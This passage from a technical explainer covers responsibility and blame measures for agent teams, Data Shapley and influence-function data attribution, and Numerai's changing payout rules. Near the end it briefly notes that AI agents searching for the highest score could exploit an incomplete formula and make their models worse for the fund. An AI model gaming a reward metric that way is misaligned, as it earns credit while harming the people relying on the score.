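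Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a number in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. The success already depends on C, so k is 0 and C's responsibility is 1. It depends on A only after we remove B, and on B only after we remove A, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. No change makes it depend on D, so D's responsibility is 0.

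The degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so they can't serve directly as shares of a payment. An agent's responsibility can also be higher for a failure than for a success. Suppose A and B both return last year's forecast, and C would have used the right one if either had found it. Correcting either searcher alone would have prevented the failure, so each has a responsibility of 1 for it.

The theory can also take into account how the success came about. Suppose C reads A's message first and opens B's only if A's is missing. Every coalition still achieves the same outcome as before, so the Shapley value gives A and B 1/6 each. But C never opened B's message. If we hold that fixed, the team would have failed without A, so A's responsibility is 1 and B's is 0. This result requires a causal model that includes whether C opened B's message. Without that variable, each searcher's responsibility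 returns to 1/2.

Some failures take more than one change to fix. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) presents a method that reruns a team of agents with different combinations of changes to find all the smallest sets of changes that would fix the failure, instead of a single cause.

### When better work brings more blame

Blame can also depend on how much better an agent could have done. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies ways to divide the gap between a team's expected score and the best score it could have achieved. For each coalition S, the paper calculates Δ(S), how many points the team would gain if the agents in S switched to the best available policies and the other agents kept theirs. The Shapley value can then divide the total among the agents.

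They argue that an agent's blame should not rise when it adopts a policy that leaves the team doing at least as well, with everyone else's policy unchanged. They call this performance monotonicity, and the Shapley value violates it. A team of two shows how. The searcher is careless but could be careful. The analyst can either use the searcher's forecast or ignore it and rely on last year's price. The team's scores are:

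| | Careless searcher | Careful searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst uses the forecast | 0 | 10 |
| Analyst ignores the forecast | 2 | 2 |

The analyst uses the careless searcher's forecast, and the team scores 10 points below its best. If the analyst changed its behavior first, the team would gain 2 points. If the searcher changed first, the team would recover all 10 points, so a later change by the analyst would add nothing. The analyst's Shapley blame is the average of its two gains, 1 point.

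The analyst then starts ignoring the forecast, which raises the score from 0 to 2. The team is now 8 points short, and neither agent can improve the score alone. The analyst adds 0 by changing first and 8 by changing second, so its blame rises to the average, 4. Its blame rises because the searcher can no longer solve the problem alone, even though the analyst did the best it could with a careless partner.

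The Banzhaf index, which limits the gains from copying an agent, weights every coalition equally:

β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ [Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without agent i. In the four-agent olive-oil team, with v in place of Δ, adding A changes the outcome for two of the eight coalitions without it, so A's Banzhaf index is 1/4. The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, 1/4. There are three coalitions of one agent and three of two agents, so each of these six has a weight of 1/12. The two coalitions that A changes are among them, so A's Shapley value is 1/6. Adding C changes the outcome for six of the eight coalitions without it, so C's Banzhaf index is 3/4. The four agents' Banzhaf indices add up to 5/4, more than the outcome of 1. If all four agents were essential, each would have an index of 1/8, and the total would be only 1/2.

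But the Banzhaf and Shapley weights are identical when there are two agents, so the analyst's Banzhaf blame also rises from 1 to 4. The Banzhaf index therefore violates performance monotonicity too, and it doesn't guarantee that blame adds up to the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null-agent condition.

One alternative, marginal contribution, assigns each agent blame for the points it could recover alone, and it satisfies performance monotonicity. The researchers also propose average participation, which divides each coalition's Δ(S) equally among the members that can affect the outcome, then averages over all non-empty coalitions. Average participation satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity, which applies only when the new policy doesn't change which agents can affect the outcome.

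| Rule | Analyst's blame, using the forecast | Analyst's blame, ignoring it | Total blame for the 10-point loss | Total blame for the 8-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley or Banzhaf | 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average participation | 2.33 | 1.33 | 7.33 | 2.67 |

Marginal contribution and average participation both reduce the analyst's blame when the analyst improves. But marginal contribution assigns too much blame in total for the first loss and none for the second, which the agents could recover only by changing together. Average participation never assigns more blame in total than the loss, but in this example it leaves two-thirds of the second loss unassigned.

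The researchers saw the same problem in a simulation where one agent could take a penalty to override another's moves across a grid. It chose when to do so by predicting the other agent's behaviour. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame when its prediction was correct, but with the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could get less blame by acting on a false prediction.

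All these calculations require knowing the agents' policies, which a developer may have to estimate from logs. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose calculating an agent's blame under every policy that fits the evidence and assigning the lowest figure, to avoid blaming the agent for the developer's uncertainty. If the true policies are among those considered, no agent gets more blame than it would with full information. But the less the developer knows, the more of the loss goes unassigned.

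## Choosing training data by its credit

So far, we have considered only how an agent's message affects the run in which the agent wrote it. Developers also save agents' messages and train later models on them. If the olive-oil wholesaler trained a new analyst on a thousand of C's reports, it would want to know which reports made the new analyst better. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which scores the answers a language model generates during training and filters out the suspect ones before the model learns from them.

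Removing a training example requires retraining the model, which usually takes far more computation than rerunning a team without one of its agents.

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed Data Shapley, which treats each training example as a player. A coalition's value is the test score of a model trained on only the examples in it. The method samples random arrival orders, as for a team of agents, but retrains the model each time an example is added.

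Early stopping reduces the number of training runs. Suppose a model trained on all thousand reports scores 80%, and a model trained on only the first 200 in one random order scores 79.9%. If the developer tolerates a gap of 0.2 points, the method stops there and gives the other 800 reports zero credit for that order. Even so, a hundred such orders would take about 20,000 training runs.

Ghorbani and Zou used the values to find mislabelled examples in three datasets. They found the errors with the fewest inspections when they checked the lowest-valued examples first. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with a simple model, logistic regression, but about as badly as random checking with the other two models.

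Accurate data can also have a low value. When the researchers valued patient records from 22 British health centres, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the best predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham, patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others. The researchers suspect that this unusual group of patients, rather than bad records, explains the negative value.

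### Estimating the effect of removal

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out credit without retraining. They measure how the model would respond if one example counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing it. Suppose a model predicts the price of oil as the average of four past prices, $10, $10, $10 and $14, each with a weight of 1. The prediction is $11. Slightly reducing the weight of the $14 price lowers the average at a rate of $0.75 per unit of weight, so the estimated prediction without that price is $10.25. The actual average of the other three prices is $10, and the error would be smaller with more data.

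For a neural network, the influence of training example z on test question q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient ∇L is the direction of parameter change that increases this error fastest, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. An example has a large positive influence if learning from it also reduces the error on q.

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the scores as how the model responds when an example is given more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

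Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences for questions that depended on them. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

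Redundancy makes it harder to identify which documents taught a model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document supported each fact, an influence-based method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. The share found by a second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

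Yu and colleagues trace many of the failures to the way these methods score words. The usual loss multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that word. If the model is 99% sure of the word that states the fact, that word's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the signal from the few words that matter. When they removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search also did well, although the distinctive invented names made that easier.

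*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the bowl-shaped assumption by calculating how a small change in an example's weight would affect every later step of training. The method keeps the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so the result applies to one particular model. In tests that removed random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B, its predictions had a 0.97 correlation with the results of actual retraining, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

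MAGIC has been much less reliable over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC's calculation overflowed for 44.7% of the blocks of text. When the researchers prevented the overflow, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the results of retraining was about 0.2, close to chance. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 for 100-step stretches of a larger model's training.

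Even accurate scores for one training run were almost useless for predicting the scores in another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across kinds of data did carry over between runs. After the researchers removed worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 139 after they removed code. A developer choosing data for a new model can therefore rely more on the value of a kind of data than on the value of a single example.

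### Calculating Shapley values during training

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide training into its individual steps. At each step, the model updates its parameters using a small batch of examples, and the method shares the resulting fall in test loss among them. Additivity then allows it to sum an example's credits over all the steps. For one step and one test question, the credit is approximately

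η g(q) · g(z) − ½ η² g(z)ᵀ H Σ g(j)

Here g is a gradient, η is the step size, the sum covers every example j in the batch, and H is now the curvature of the loss on the test question. The first term is positive when z moves the model in a direction that helps with q. The second term accounts for overlap with the rest of the batch.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, which starts at 0 and has an ideal value of 10, and the loss is half the squared distance between the two. The loss starts at 50. An example that moves the number to 2 reduces the loss to 32, so its credit is 18. Three copies of that example in the same batch move the number to 6 and reduce the loss to 8. The first term alone gives each copy a credit of 20, the same as it would give a single example. Including the second term lowers each copy's credit to 14, so the three credits add up to the true reduction of 42.

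The simpler version, with only the first term, adds almost nothing to training time, while the full version roughly doubles it. Wang and colleagues used both to train GPT-2, an early language model, on a large public collection of text. The full version assigned negative values to about 16% of the texts. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

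The method assumes that each step starts from the parameters the full run produced, so it misses how removing an early example would have changed later steps. It also needs the test questions before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) emphasises, so the wholesaler couldn't use it in the summer to value reports by their effect on forecasts of November prices.

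The original formula also applies only to plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each update using earlier ones. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under Adam, the original scores had a correlation of about 0.11 with true contributions, though it also gives 0.74 for their agreement with measured changes in performance. The paper's version for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of the normal training speed.

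### Why the highest-valued examples can be a poor selection

The usual way to choose k training examples is to take the k with the highest Shapley values. This can fail even when the values are exact.

Suppose a developer has three copies of one strong example and one different example. One or more copies are worth 6 in total, and the different example always adds 1.5. The copies share the 6 equally, so the Shapley values are 2, 2, 2 and 1.5. If the developer chooses the two examples with the highest values, both are copies and together are worth 6, while one copy and the different example are worth 7.5.

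| Rule | Credit of each copy | Credit of the different example | Value of the top one | Value of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Best possible choice | | | 6 | 7.5 |

Leave-one-out picks the best pair but the wrong single example. No rule that treats identical examples equally can always get both right. Such a rule must rank the different example above all three copies, below all three, or level with them. Ranking it first fails when the developer can use only one example, and ranking it last fails when the developer can use two. If they are level, the result depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

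If three people each supply a copy of the same data, it is fair to give them equal credit. But once the developer has chosen one copy, the other two add nothing, and a fixed score can't reflect that. So scores that divide past credit fairly can't be relied on to rank data for future selection.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove a broader result. No rule based only on Shapley values can guarantee better performance than a coin toss when deciding whether one set of training data is at least as good as another or worse. They treat the decision as a hypothesis test and score each rule by adding two probabilities: that it is right when the first set is at least as good, and that it is right when the first set is worse. Each is the lowest probability over all possible utility functions, meaning all possible ways of assigning values to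 coalitions. A coin toss scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

Their example has three data owners and a test that covers three topics equally. In the first case, each owner has data on a different topic, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have data on the first two topics, and owner 3 has data on the last. Whichever of owners 1 and 2 arrives first adds 2/3 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/3. Owner 3 always adds 1/3, so the Shapley values are the same as in the first case.

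Suppose a developer who sees three values of 1/3 must say whether the data of owners 1 and 2 is worse than the data of owners 1 and 3. Both pairs score 2/3 in the first world, but in the second, owners 1 and 2 score 2/3 and owners 1 and 3 score 1, so "worse" is the right answer only in the second. The developer sees the same values in both worlds and so says "worse" with the same probability p in each. The chance of being right is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, which add up to 1.

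Wang and colleagues show that such a pair of worlds exists for any set of Shapley values and any two sets of data, because Shapley values discard most of the information about coalitions. Twenty examples form more than a million non-empty coalitions but have only 20 Shapley values. The result also holds for leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and it covers even utility functions that no real training process would produce. It also doesn't account for other evidence the developer may have. For example, a developer who estimates Shapley values by retraining has already measured the scores of many coalitions and can use them directly.

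### When Shapley values select well

Wang and colleagues also identify utility functions for which taking the top k is always optimal. In these, each example has a fixed weight, and the value of a set depends only on its total weight:

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where the sum covers the examples in S and f never decreases. The researchers call these monotonically transformed modular functions. They allow diminishing returns, since f can level off. But replacing a lighter example with a heavier one never makes a set worse, so the heavier example's Shapley value is at least as high.

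The three copies and the different example don't fit this form. One copy is worth more than the different example, so it must have a larger weight. Two copies would then have to be worth at least as much as one copy and the different example together, but two copies are worth 6 and the other pair is worth 7.5.

Selecting data by Shapley value also works well when the data contains errors, provided that replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts. The researchers' main experiments compared the top-valued examples with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the Shapley selection was about as good as the average random subset and much worse than the best one. When the researchers gave many examples the wrong label, the Shapley selection came close to the best random subset or beat it. This fits the GPT-2 result, where the gain came from removing harmful texts.

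A developer can fit a function of this form to the already measured coalition scores to check in advance whether the values are likely to help. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of error, a closer fit generally meant a better selection, but when the fit was poor, the selection could be good or bad.

### Choosing examples in sequence

Later work confirms that redundancy is a problem and makes each choice depend on the earlier ones. In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) study data with diminishing returns, assuming also that adding an example never lowers the total value. An example may add less value to all the others than it has alone. The largest such drop, as a fraction of the example's value alone, is the curvature, c. They prove that the top k examples by Shapley value are together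 worth at least (1 − c)² times as much as the best possible selection.

If every example keeps at least half of its solo value, the guarantee is 25%. A copy loses all of its value when other copies are present, so c is 1 and the guarantee is zero. The bound is pessimistic, since the two copies in the earlier example still achieve 80% of the best result.

On eight datasets, Chi and colleagues computed the best order of selection exactly, and the best existing method fell 8 to 24% short of it. When they made the examples in each class more alike by averaging their features, the mean accuracy of Shapley selection dropped from 0.738 to 0.595. Some of that drop may have come from the averaging itself, which removes information any selection method would need.

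Their alternative counts how many test questions resemble at least one chosen training example, and repeatedly adds the example that covers the most new questions, so a second copy of an example adds nothing. In a test, they chose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions (5%) for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy was 63.9%, a small improvement over 62.8% for a random choice and 62.9% for a strong method based on similarity.

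Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply to the negative theorem more directly. They agree that Shapley values can't identify the best data for an arbitrary utility function, but point out that functions produced by real training have more structure. For a single test question, a training example usually either helps or hurts, regardless of which other examples are present. Under that assumption, they prove that the sum of a set's Shapley values for that question is a good predictor of whether the model will answer it correctly.

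Their method, NASH, therefore keeps a separate Shapley value for each test question. It adds examples one at a time to maximise

Σ −exp(−λ × total Shapley value for the question)

where the sum covers the test questions and λ controls how quickly further credit for the same question stops counting. Suppose the copies help only with one question and the different example only with another, and λ is 1. The first copy raises the total by 0.86 and the different example would raise it by 0.78, so NASH chooses a copy. A second copy would then add only 0.12, so the next choice is the different example.

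NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size in the main experiments, which included fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B. It needs no extra training runs, because the runs used to estimate the ordinary Data Shapley values already show which questions each model got right. Once those values were known, choosing 10,000 examples out of 20,000 took less than a minute. The method depends on test questions that represent future use, because an example gets no credit for helping with a question that isn't in the test set.

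### Data that shapes later data

Most of these methods assume that removing one example leaves the rest of the dataset unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines the case where a model's own behaviour determines what it learns from next. Suppose searcher A finds a useful harvest forecast on a government website, and training on that success makes A visit the site more often. Many of A's later training records then exist only because of the first one. If a developer deletes the first record and retrains on the others, most of its effect remains.

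*RL-IF* (2026) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where earlier methods measured a record's influence only within the round of training that used it. The record can also affect later rounds, through the updated parameters and the data that the updated model collects. To measure the full effect, the developer would have to retrain from the original round without the record and let the agent collect all its later data again.

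## Paying thousands of models for a hedge fund's returns

Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, wants to divide credit for its investment returns among thousands of prediction models, and it uses that credit to choose between them. Outsiders build the models, increasingly with AI agents. The fund manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. Numerai has replaced its credit rule several times, usually because the old rule paid for models that didn't help the fund.

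### From a prediction to a return

Each participant submits a model's ranking of stocks. Numerai averages the rankings into a single prediction, which it calls the Meta Model. A program called the optimiser turns the Meta Model into a portfolio, within limits on risk and on how much the fund trades. The fund then holds the portfolio and makes or loses money.

A model's weight in the average is its stake, the amount of Numerai's crypto token, NMR, that its owner puts at risk. According to Numerai's *Staking*, a model without a stake gets a score but has no weight. At the end of the scoring period, a positive score earns the owner more NMR, and a negative score destroys part of the stake. Suppose two models have stakes of 100 NMR each, and one stake grows by 10% while the other shrinks by 10%. If both owners leave their tokens in, the weights move from 50% each to 55% and 45%.

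Numerai therefore never has to decide which models to keep. But owners can also add or withdraw tokens, so a model's weight depends on its owner's wealth and confidence as well as its past credit.

### Paying for what the Meta Model lacks

The simplest rule pays each model according to the correlation between its predictions and the target, a number Numerai later assigns to each stock based on its return. Numerai calls this correlation CORR.

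Suppose models P, Q and R have equal stakes. P and Q submit identical predictions, R's are uncorrelated with theirs, and all three have a correlation of 0.03 with the target. CORR pays them equally. But averaging two different predictions cancels some of their errors, so R is more useful than a second copy of P. If the shared prediction of P and Q has weight a and R has weight 1 − a, the Meta Model's correlation with the target is

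0.03 / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

With equal stakes, a is 2/3 and the correlation is 0.0402. The best weight is 1/2, which gives 0.0424.

Numerai first tried to pay for usefulness with leave-one-out credit. Numerai's *MMC(2)* describes this score, called Meta Model Contribution (MMC), which measured how much worse the Meta Model became without each model. Removing either P or Q raises the correlation from 0.0402 to 0.0424, so each gets a credit of −0.0022. Removing R lowers it to 0.03, so R's credit is +0.0102.

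The second version removes the part of a model's prediction that the Meta Model already contains and scores only what is left, the residual. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation. After putting the predictions on a common scale, it comes to

MMC(i) = cov(pᵢ, t) − βᵢ × cov(m, t), with βᵢ = cov(pᵢ, m) / var(m)

Here pᵢ is the model's prediction, m is the Meta Model, t is the target, and cov and var are covariance and variance. The number βᵢ measures the model's overlap with the Meta Model. It is 1.2 for P and Q and 0.6 for R. Each model's covariance with the target is 0.03, and so is the Meta Model's. P and Q therefore score 0.03 − 1.2 × 0.03 = −0.006, and R scores 0.03 − 0.6 × 0.03 = +0.012. A participant who submitted the Meta Model would score 0.

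A residual score shows whether a model should have slightly more weight. Raising R's stake by 1% increases the Meta Model's correlation by about 0.00005, while raising P's by 1% reduces it by about half that amount.

### Following credit through the optimiser

CORR and MMC both score predictions before the optimiser turns them into a portfolio. The optimiser limits how much the portfolio can depend on any one feature of the stocks, so some of the information in the Meta Model never reaches the portfolio. The owner of a model that mostly ranks companies by size could earn a lot when large companies do well, even though the optimiser keeps most of the bet on size out of the portfolio. In 2022, Numerai's *True Contribution Details* introduced a score meant to fix this by measuring each model's effect on the portfolio's return.

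Numerai again started with leave-one-out. It removed one model, ran the optimiser on the rest, and compared the return with that of the full set. The final version of True Contribution addressed four faults in this method.

| Fault of leave-one-out | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The score depended heavily on the size of the stake, so identical predictions could get different scores | Measure the change in return per unit of stake |
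| A model with no stake always scored 0 | Calculate the effect of a first, very small stake |
| A model with a small stake scored almost 0 | Measure the change in return per unit of stake |
| The score depended on what the fund already held, because the optimiser limits trading | Start from an empty portfolio and remove the limit on trading |

The change in the portfolio's return per unit of a model's stake is a gradient. To calculate it, Numerai had to differentiate through the optimiser, so it used cvxpylayers, a software package that finds how the solution of an optimisation problem shifts when its inputs change slightly. One run of the optimiser gives the gradient for every model, so Numerai no longer needed a separate run for each.

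Numerai then added random dropout. It set a random half of the stakes to zero, calculated the gradients, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. This makes each score depend less on who else is staking. Scores from separate runs with different random choices had a correlation of 99.5% with each other and about 90% with the gradients calculated without dropout.

The example of P, Q and R shows the effect if the residual score replaces the portfolio's return. Dropout leaves one of seven non-empty coalitions, all equally likely, much as in the Banzhaf value. When only R remains, P's prediction is entirely new and scores 0.03. When all three remain, it scores −0.006, and in the other five cases it scores 0. P's average is therefore +0.003, and dropout raises R's average from 0.012 to 0.015. Dropout rewards redundancy because P would be valuable if Q left, and Numerai notes that models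 constantly drop in and out of the Meta Model. With thousands of small stakes, a random half usually resembles the whole, so dropout matters less than in this example.

Paying in proportion to stake also removes the advantage that clones can have under the Shapley value. An owner who splits one stake between two identical Numerai models earns the same total. But Numerai told participants that increasing the combined stake too far could in theory make a model's True Contribution negative, because the fund would do better with less of that model.

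A gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If P and Q both had negative gradients and their owners withdrew at the same time, the fund would lose a useful prediction. Numerai's stakes usually change gradually and each round brings new scores, so the system can adjust along the way, unlike the wholesaler who removed three agents together. Fixing the fourth fault also had a drawback, because the score was now based on a hypothetical portfolio that the fund never held.

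Numerai compared True Contribution with its other scores over about 30 rounds and found that CORR added little to predicting it once the other scores were accounted for. The best predictor was a model's correlation with the target after removing from its predictions anything that 420 standard features could explain. This suggests that Numerai had been paying, through CORR, for many predictions that participants could get directly from those features.

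### Harmful models that kept earning

From 9 April 2022, participants could stake on True Contribution, but they could still stake on CORR alone. So a model that lowered the fund's return could keep gaining weight if its correlation was good enough.

In a late 2023 post, Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, reported that this had happened. Many large stakers had persistently negative True Contribution that year, far worse than Numerai's own benchmark models, but they lost hardly any stake because they had bet only on CORR. Stakes returned 30.65% on average over a year in which both the Meta Model and the fund did poorly.

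The report about large stakers is the more important evidence of bad selection, although Craib didn't say how much of the Meta Model they controlled. The average return shows that Numerai was paying generously for poor results, but not which models gained weight, since all the weights would have stayed the same if every stake had grown by 30.65%.

Making True Contribution compulsory might have solved this problem, but Craib had two objections to the score itself. Participants couldn't calculate it, because it depended on an optimiser they couldn't see. It also depended on the optimiser's settings, which differed between Numerai's two funds, changed from time to time, and varied with the amount of money under management. A model's credit could change even if its predictions and the market stayed the same.

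Craib proposed returning to MMC, which participants could calculate themselves because Numerai now published the Meta Model's predictions. The old MMC had left out some factors the optimiser took into account, such as how hard it is for a large fund to buy shares in small companies. A new target called Teager would build most of these factors into the score. Everyone would have to stake on MMC alone, at the same multiplier, and Craib hoped fewer people would stake as a result. Anyone who stopped staking could still submit predictions.

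Numerai adopted only part of this plan. From 2 January 2024, it paid according to 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC. The announcement, reproduced in *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024), gives three reasons: MMC was more stable than True Contribution, participants could calculate it, and the fund's performance had been most stable when Numerai paid for MMC. But the payout target did not change. Numerai's *New Target for Payouts and Data V5.2* describes the January 2026 switch as the first since April 2023. The new rule therefore started without the target that Craib had used to argue that MMC would come close to True Contribution.

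### Objections from participants

Several participants thought MMC was unfair. In Numerai's discussion thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one pointed out that Numerai first uses a model to build the Meta Model and then pays only for what the Meta Model still lacks. If the Meta Model predicted the target perfectly, every model would have an MMC of 0, and nobody would earn anything for producing it.

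In this extreme case, the scores of P, Q and R add up to zero, and under this formula the scores of any set of models nearly do. The Meta Model is the stake-weighted average of the models' predictions, so the parts of those predictions that it lacks cancel out when weighted by the same stakes. MMC can therefore move tokens from overweighted models to underweighted ones, but it can't divide the fund's profit among the models that earned it. If Numerai had paid for MMC alone, as Craib proposed, stakers as a group would have earned almost nothing, however well the fund did.

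Numerai's side replied that a model with a good CORR but no MMC adds nothing to what the company and other participants already have. Another participant wondered whether past payouts had already paid for the Meta Model. The first participant answered that Numerai has to rebuild it from new predictions every round, and that people would stop submitting them if they weren't paid.

Both positions are reasonable because the two sides want to use credit for different purposes. Numerai wants to know how to change the weights, which it can learn from the residual score. Participants want a share of what they produced together, which is closer to the purpose of the Shapley value. Adding CORR to the formula is a compromise between these aims.

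Some participants also proposed calculating each model's MMC against a Meta Model built without that model. Numerai replied that most stakes were too small for this to matter, and that participants couldn't do the calculation themselves because they don't have one another's predictions.

Another complaint was that weak models lost influence too slowly. In Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, a participant estimated that people whose models fell far short of the standard controlled half of the Meta Model, and that the problem would take years to correct itself. The speed of this correction depended partly on the payout factor, which multiplied all gains and losses. The factor was a fixed threshold divided by the total amount staked, capped at 1, so once the total passed the threshold, further staking slowed the correction.

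Suppose the payout factor is 0.1 and Numerai pays P, Q and R according to 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC. In the first round, R's stake grows by 0.39% and P's and Q's each grow by 0.03%, so R's share of the Meta Model rises from 33.3% to 33.4%. If the correlations stay the same, R's share will reach about 40% after 100 rounds, well below the best share of 50%.

The participant suggested multiplying MMC by 5 or 10. That would move good models up faster, but it would do the same for lucky ones, because real scores vary from round to round.

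### Larger multipliers and longer waits

Numerai changed the payout formula three times in 2026. The table applies each formula to the same scores. Every model has a CORR of 0.03, while MMC is −0.006 for P and Q and +0.012 for R.

| Rounds starting from | Formula | P and Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC | 0.009 | 0.050 |
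| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC | 0 | 0.270 |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC | 0.048 | 0.624 |

Numerai (2026) raised both multipliers in January but raised the one on CORR by a larger proportion, which made redundant models like P and Q relatively better off. In August, it increased the weight on MMC from three times the weight on CORR to five times, and P and Q would have earned nothing. The November formula restored the four-to-one ratio of 2024.

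Numerai now locks up separate tokens for each round, so the large August multipliers don't mean that participants suddenly risked far more. Under the old system, one token backed every round in progress, up to 24 at once, as Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* explains. A participant who now stakes in every round puts about 1/64 of the total in each, so R's 27% gain in one round is about 0.4% of its owner's whole stake.

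In August, the target also changed from 20 to 60 trading days of returns. According to Numerai's *Scoring*, a round now takes about 12 weeks to resolve instead of about four. So if a model stops working in September, its weight will keep rising or falling based on its earlier results until December, unless its owner moves their own tokens.

Since November, Numerai has used NCORR and NMMC, versions of CORR and MMC that first remove known risk factors from each prediction. It also scheduled a penalty, for rounds from 14 November, on models whose predictions change a lot from one round to the next, because they make the fund trade more. A model with an average change of 0.2 on Numerai's scale would keep only about 54% of any gain. The payout rules now account, in simplified form, for the risk factors and trading limits that the portfolio optimiser had always handled.

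The November rules also allow a gain of up to 200% of a round's stake, while the maximum loss remains 100%. Suppose a model's formula score is +1.5 in half the rounds and −1.5 in the other half. It has no skill on average, but its owner gains 150% in the good rounds and loses only 100% in the bad ones, for an average gain of 25%. With the previous limits of 100% in both directions, the average would have been zero. The new limits therefore reward volatility, but only when some scores are low enough to reach the loss limit.

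### The gradient returns

Numerai revived gradient credit in Signals, a separate tournament in which participants use their own data. Numerai's *Introducing Alpha* describes Meta Portfolio Contribution (MPC) as the gradient of a combined portfolio's score with respect to each model's stake. For rounds from 2 September 2025, Numerai paid 0.3 × Alpha + 0.8 × MPC, where Alpha is the model's own score. Numerai wrote in *Signals Alpha, MPC, and Turnover* that it did this because the merged Signals prediction added nothing to the main Meta Model.

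MPC avoided the main objections to True Contribution by leaving out the optimiser. A fixed formula removed risk factors from each prediction and gave less weight to stocks that were volatile or hard to trade. Numerai released the formula and historical data so participants could train models for it.

This version lasted about a year. In August 2026, Numerai (2026) announced that it would replace MPC with a simpler residual score, calculated against a new target, for rounds from 25 September. As in 2024, Numerai moved from a gradient through a portfolio to a formula that participants could follow more easily, and relied on the target to represent the fund's needs.

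### Agents as participants

A public formula is especially useful to AI agents, which can test many models against it before staking anything. In early 2026, Numerai released tools that let agents do this work with little supervision. Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026) describes how an agent can run experiments for hours, diagnose failures, submit predictions and stake on them. Hedgeweek reports more than 100,000 sessions through Numerai's agent interface since its launch. However, an agent may use a session only to check a model's past scores, so this figure doesn't show how much of the Meta Model is controlled by agents.

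Agents also make faults in the formula more harmful. When Numerai introduced Alpha, it warned that an incomplete score could lead people with excellent models to make them worse for the fund to earn more. An agent that automatically searches for the highest score could find such opportunities faster than a person, even without intending to exploit them.

### Returns after the rule changes

The fund did well after Numerai dropped True Contribution. Crypto Briefing's *Numerai secures $500M from JPMorgan to scale its AI-driven hedge fund* reports a 25% return for 2024, the first year of the new rule. But whether the rule caused this can't be determined from the public record. Numerai released a dataset with 244 new features in the same month as the rule change, and another covering a different set of stocks in July 2024. The new data may have helped participants build better models, and market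 conditions also changed.

The later changes have the same problem. The January 2026 multipliers and target followed a December dataset with 186 new features, and the November scores came three weeks after Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026), which replaced the features again. Numerai also says the Meta Model outperforms any of its internal models. That supports combining predictions, but a simple average with equal weights might also outperform those models.

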